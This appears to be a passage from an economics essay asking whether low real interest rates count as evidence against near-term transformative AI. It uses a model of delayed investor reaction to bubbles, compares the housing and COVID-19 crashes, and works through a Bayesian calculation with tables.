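Forecasts based on this sort of evidence run from the late 2020s to about 2050. Halperin called the scenario in *AI 2027*, a report that describes runaway progress within a few years, "a little crazy", but thought it had enough substance to deserve some weight. He put the chance of something very dramatic happening before 2030 at 10% to 15%, and the chance of it happening between 2035 and 2050 at 50% to 80%.

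Halperin's own forecast is much bolder than the one he infers from interest rates. Spreading his middle figure for 2035 to 2050 evenly over those years gives a little under a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2043, close to Cotra's timeline. In the 2023 essay's model, investors who shared that view would raise the 30-year real rate by about three percentage points. Halperin told Benzell and Fradkin that he relies mainly on other evidence and uses interest rates as a sanity check, especially on the very shortest timelines.

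### Why informed investors might wait

Some investors may know that a price is wrong and choose not to trade against it. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier 2003) models a stock market that rises quickly, at first for good reasons. At some unknown date those reasons stop justifying the rise, but less informed buyers keep pushing prices up. Informed investors discover this one after another, and none of them knows whether she is among the first or the last. Prices collapse only once a certain fraction of them have sold. Each investor therefore risks selling too early and missing further gains, or selling too late and being caught in the crash.

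The best moment to sell follows from a simple comparison. Let h be the chance per year that prices collapse, β (beta) the fraction of the price that would disappear, g the yearly growth of the price, and r the safe interest rate. An investor should sell once

h × β > g − r

because the expected loss from staying is then larger than the extra return.

Suppose share prices rise 20 percentage points a year faster than a safe investment. The good reasons for that growth have a 5% chance per year of running out, and once they do, the shares' true value grows no faster than the safe investment. It then takes six years for all the informed investors to notice, and the price crashes once half of them have sold. Half have noticed after three years, but each waits about 13 months before selling, so the crash comes just over four years after the overpricing began and wipes out 56% of the price.

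Together, these investors have enough money to correct the price at any time after the third year, whereas in Shleifer and Vishny's model the informed investors run out of capital. But most of the delay comes from investors discovering the truth slowly, and only about a quarter comes from their waiting to sell. Brunnermeier notes in his lecture slides that if the informed investors all learned the truth at once, the race to sell first would end the bubble immediately.

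Abreu and Brunnermeier give the example of Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed an $8.2 billion fund for George Soros during the internet boom. Druckenmiller knew that technology shares were overvalued but expected the boom to last a little longer. He resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. Julian Robertson refused to buy technology shares, but his fund closed because it could not match the returns of investors who bought them.

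The model fits those shares much better than it fits long-term bonds. Investors in the model wait because waiting earns them 20 percentage points a year. When Halperin gave the interview, 30-year inflation-linked bonds yielded 2.6% and 10-year ones yielded 1.8%, so an investor who moved from 30-year to 10-year bonds gave up only 0.8 percentage points a year.

The same rule applies to someone betting against the bonds. Holding that position costs about 2% a year, and she would make about 44% if investors came to accept Cotra's timeline. She should bet once she thinks the chance of that happening is more than 4.5% a year (0.02/0.44). In the stock market example, investors hold on until the chance of a crash reaches 36% a year.

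Informed investors would therefore stay out of the bond market only if they expected hardly anyone else to change their mind soon. A commenter under the 2023 essay described how this could happen. The investors most open to arguments about AI may already have accepted them, while most others remain sceptical. An investor who expects nobody else to be persuaded for several years has no reason to bet, and anyone who might have bet before her can foresee that she won't and will stay out too.

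### What could end the wait

In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, an unexpected public event can lead informed investors to stop waiting and sell, even if it contains no new information about what shares are worth. Each knows that the others have seen it too, and tries to sell before they do. A date known in advance has no such effect, because investors have already allowed for it. If too few investors sell after an event, the others learn that the overpricing is less widely known than they feared. Even those who sold then buy back their shares, and the bubble is less likely to burst for a while.

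Italy's outbreak and lockdown in February 2020 fit this description well, because they surprised investors everywhere over the same few days. But the Wuhan lockdown was just as public and surprising, and American shares hardly moved. If the model applies, too few American investors in January thought shares were overpriced for any signal to trigger a sell-off.

For AI, the obvious candidate is a jump in measured economic growth, but this might come very late. Fradkin found it hard to imagine investors expecting growth of 30% before the economy had grown by 10% or 20%, or before spending on data centres had reached 5% or 10% of GDP. Halperin put the big technology companies' capital spending at about 1% of American GDP in the previous year, but replied that interest rates depend on expected growth, so they can rise before anyone has built the data centres. Benzell suspected that, before rates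 moved, readers of Halperin's paper would already be convinced that transformative AI was coming. Halperin answered that this depends on how efficient markets are, which is the point in dispute.

A market price for AI forecasts might shorten the delay. Halperin complained that nobody can place a large long-term bet on economic growth or the arrival of advanced AI. The best contract he knew of, on the prediction exchange Kalshi, pays out if an AI system passes a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus collect opinions, but users lose no money when they are wrong. The housing crash suggests that a public price would have only a limited effect, since the wider market for risky debt stayed calm for months after traders could follow the ABX index.

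Abreu and Brunnermeier also consider sudden falls in price, which all investors can see. The equivalent for AI would be a sharp rise in real rates. But investors could attribute the 2022 rise to inflation and central banks, and a rise with an ordinary explanation is unlikely to make them think of explosive growth. Halperin said he would be "pretty surprised" if real rates rose by another percentage point, though he declined to say how much this would change his forecast.

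Nobody can predict which news investors will treat as a signal. In the 1980s American traders reacted strongly to trade figures. By the late 1990s they ignored those figures and paid close attention to what Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, said. None of the AI models released since 2022 has led investors to price bonds as if AI will transform the economy.

### Whether enough investors have considered the question

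Abreu and Brunnermeier assume that many well-funded investors already know the price is wrong. Critics of the interest-rate argument doubt this is true of AI. One of them estimated in 2023 that investors who took human-level AI by the 2030s seriously controlled less than $1 trillion, and said financial analysts almost never mentioned the possibility. These investors had mostly bought shares in chipmakers and AI companies, which they considered a better bet than interest rates. They had made good profits for a decade, but a much larger group who disagreed was always ready to sell to them.

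Defenders of the essay named prominent exceptions. The fund manager Cathie Wood expected human-level AI within 6 to 12 years and thought it could raise economic growth to 30–50% a year. Masayoshi Son raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the expectation of superhuman AI by 2047. The defenders also said the critics' argument would count against anyone who hopes to beat the market, since all such investors believe they have noticed something others have missed.

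Wood and Son are weaker evidence than they seem, because both bet on companies, and the effect on bonds depends on how much money such people control. Halperin described asset prices as roughly an average of investors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth, though he was struck by how little economists have worked out about markets in which investors disagree. Suppose investors with 5% of all wealth accept Cotra's timeline and the rest ignore AI. If he is right, the 30-year real rate rises by only about 0.16 percentage points (5% of 3.1). For it to rise by one point, investors with about a third of all wealth would have to accept the timeline.

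Halperin also gave a description more favorable to his argument, in which prices reflect the beliefs of the "marginal" trader, whose next purchase or sale sets the price. That trader is likely to have unusually good information or a strong reason to trade. If so, a few well-funded experts could be enough to correct the price. Much of the dispute about attention depends on which of his descriptions better fits the Treasury market. The second is more plausible for a small mispricing, which a few funds can afford to correct, than for one that would take trillions of dollars to correct.

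It was easier to believe in January 2023 that investors were neglecting AI completely, because few people outside the technology industry were thinking about advanced AI then. Since then, PIMCO and the Minneapolis Fed have written about AI and interest rates, and so have academics, for example in *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025).

Still, an investor can read a lot about data centres and productivity without asking whether the economy might grow by 30% a year or whether everyone might die. She may also see little point in asking if *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* is right that the profits would come too late to be worth much to her.

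Habits inside investment firms could prolong the delay. In a forum discussion of the COVID-19 crash, one participant suggested that traders bet confidently only in their own field. The participant reasoned that a trader who bets on an epidemic and loses may lose her job, but risks very little by keeping quiet along with everyone else, so colleagues consult each other until the decision seems inevitable. This is a guess about firms the participant had not studied, but it would apply more strongly to AI, where nothing like the daily count of COVID-19 cases forces a decision.

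### What four years of silence are worth

Imagine someone who thinks it equally likely that transformative AI is near (within about ten years) or far away. Let q be the probability that, if it is near, investors would already have raised real rates to match. If it is far away, assume that rates stay low for certain. Low rates then have a probability of 1 − q if AI is near and 1 if it is far, so by Bayes' rule her belief that AI is near should fall from 50% to

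0.5(1 − q) / [0.5(1 − q) + 0.5] = (1 − q)/(2 − q)

The table also shows the result for people who started with other beliefs.

| Chance that investors would have priced near AI by now (q) | Starting belief 20% | Starting belief 50% | Starting belief 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% | 9% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 44% | 76% |

When q is 0.9, low rates are ten times as likely if AI is far away as if it is near, so they are strong evidence that it is far away. The ratio falls to only 1.25 when q is 0.2, which makes low rates very weak evidence.

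We can roughly estimate q from the two crashes. The simplest assumption is that investors who haven't yet reacted have the same chance of reacting each month, however long they have delayed. The delay then follows an exponential distribution. If its mean is m years, the chance that investors still haven't reacted after t years is e^(−t/m). The table measures t from ChatGPT's release, rounded to four years ago, and starts with a 50% chance that transformative AI is near.

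| Mean delay | Closest case | Chance of silence after four years, if AI is near | Remaining belief that AI is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | COVID-19, from the Wuhan lockdown | Almost none | About 0% |
| One year | Housing, from the peak in house prices | 2% | 2% |
| Two years | Housing, from Bank A's warning | 14% | 12% |
| Three years | Housing, from the 2004 debate | 26% | 21% |
| Four years | None | 37% | 27% |
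| Ten years | None | 67% | 40% |

COVID-19 is therefore useless to critics as a measure of the delay. The housing crash helps them more, but even its longest delay would lower someone's probability estimate from 50% to 21%. For her estimate to fall only to 45%, she would have to expect an average delay of about 20 years.

Few people would be sure of any single mean delay. Someone who gives equal weight to means of one month, two years and ten years should put the chance of silence if AI is near at 27%, the average of the three results, and end up with a 21% belief that AI is near. If it is near, there is now an 83% chance that the ten-year mean is correct, because the shorter delays would probably have ended already. Each further year of low rates will therefore lower that person's belief by less than the year before.

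### Where the calculation is weakest

Two cases can't determine a probability distribution, and critics picked these two because investors had been slow, so typical delays may be much shorter. The assumption that investors could react at any time may also be wrong. If they respond only to a public signal, and the only signal that will move the bond market is a jump in economic growth, then interest rates will almost certainly show no reaction until that jump, and the lack of one over the past four years is almost no evidence about transformative AI.

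The starting date is as arbitrary as it was for the two crashes. Halperin became alarmed about AI in the summer of 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, an earlier language model. Counting from then, a mean delay of two years leaves a belief of 5% instead of 12%. If the evidence became persuasive only a year ago, it leaves 38%.

The assumption that rates are certain to be low if AI is far away matters less. Investors sometimes price in dangers that never arrive, as they did before the year 2000, but a 10% chance of such a false alarm about AI would raise the result for q = 0.5 only from 33% to 36%. Doubt about the premise that expecting transformative AI would raise real rates makes more difference. Someone who is 80% sure of that premise and assumes a mean delay of two years should end up at 24% instead of 12%.

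A more basic problem is that transformative AI could be near even though nothing published so far gives good reason to expect it, and investors can't price evidence that nobody has. Suppose that if AI is near, there is a 50% chance that public evidence has justified expecting it since 2022. Even if investors reacted instantly to such evidence, q would be only 0.5, and low rates would still leave a 33% belief that AI is near.

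People can use this defence if they expect a sudden breakthrough, or if they work at an AI company and have seen results that it keeps secret. Someone convinced by METR's chart and the public record of AI progress can't use it, because bond investors have had the same evidence for just as long.
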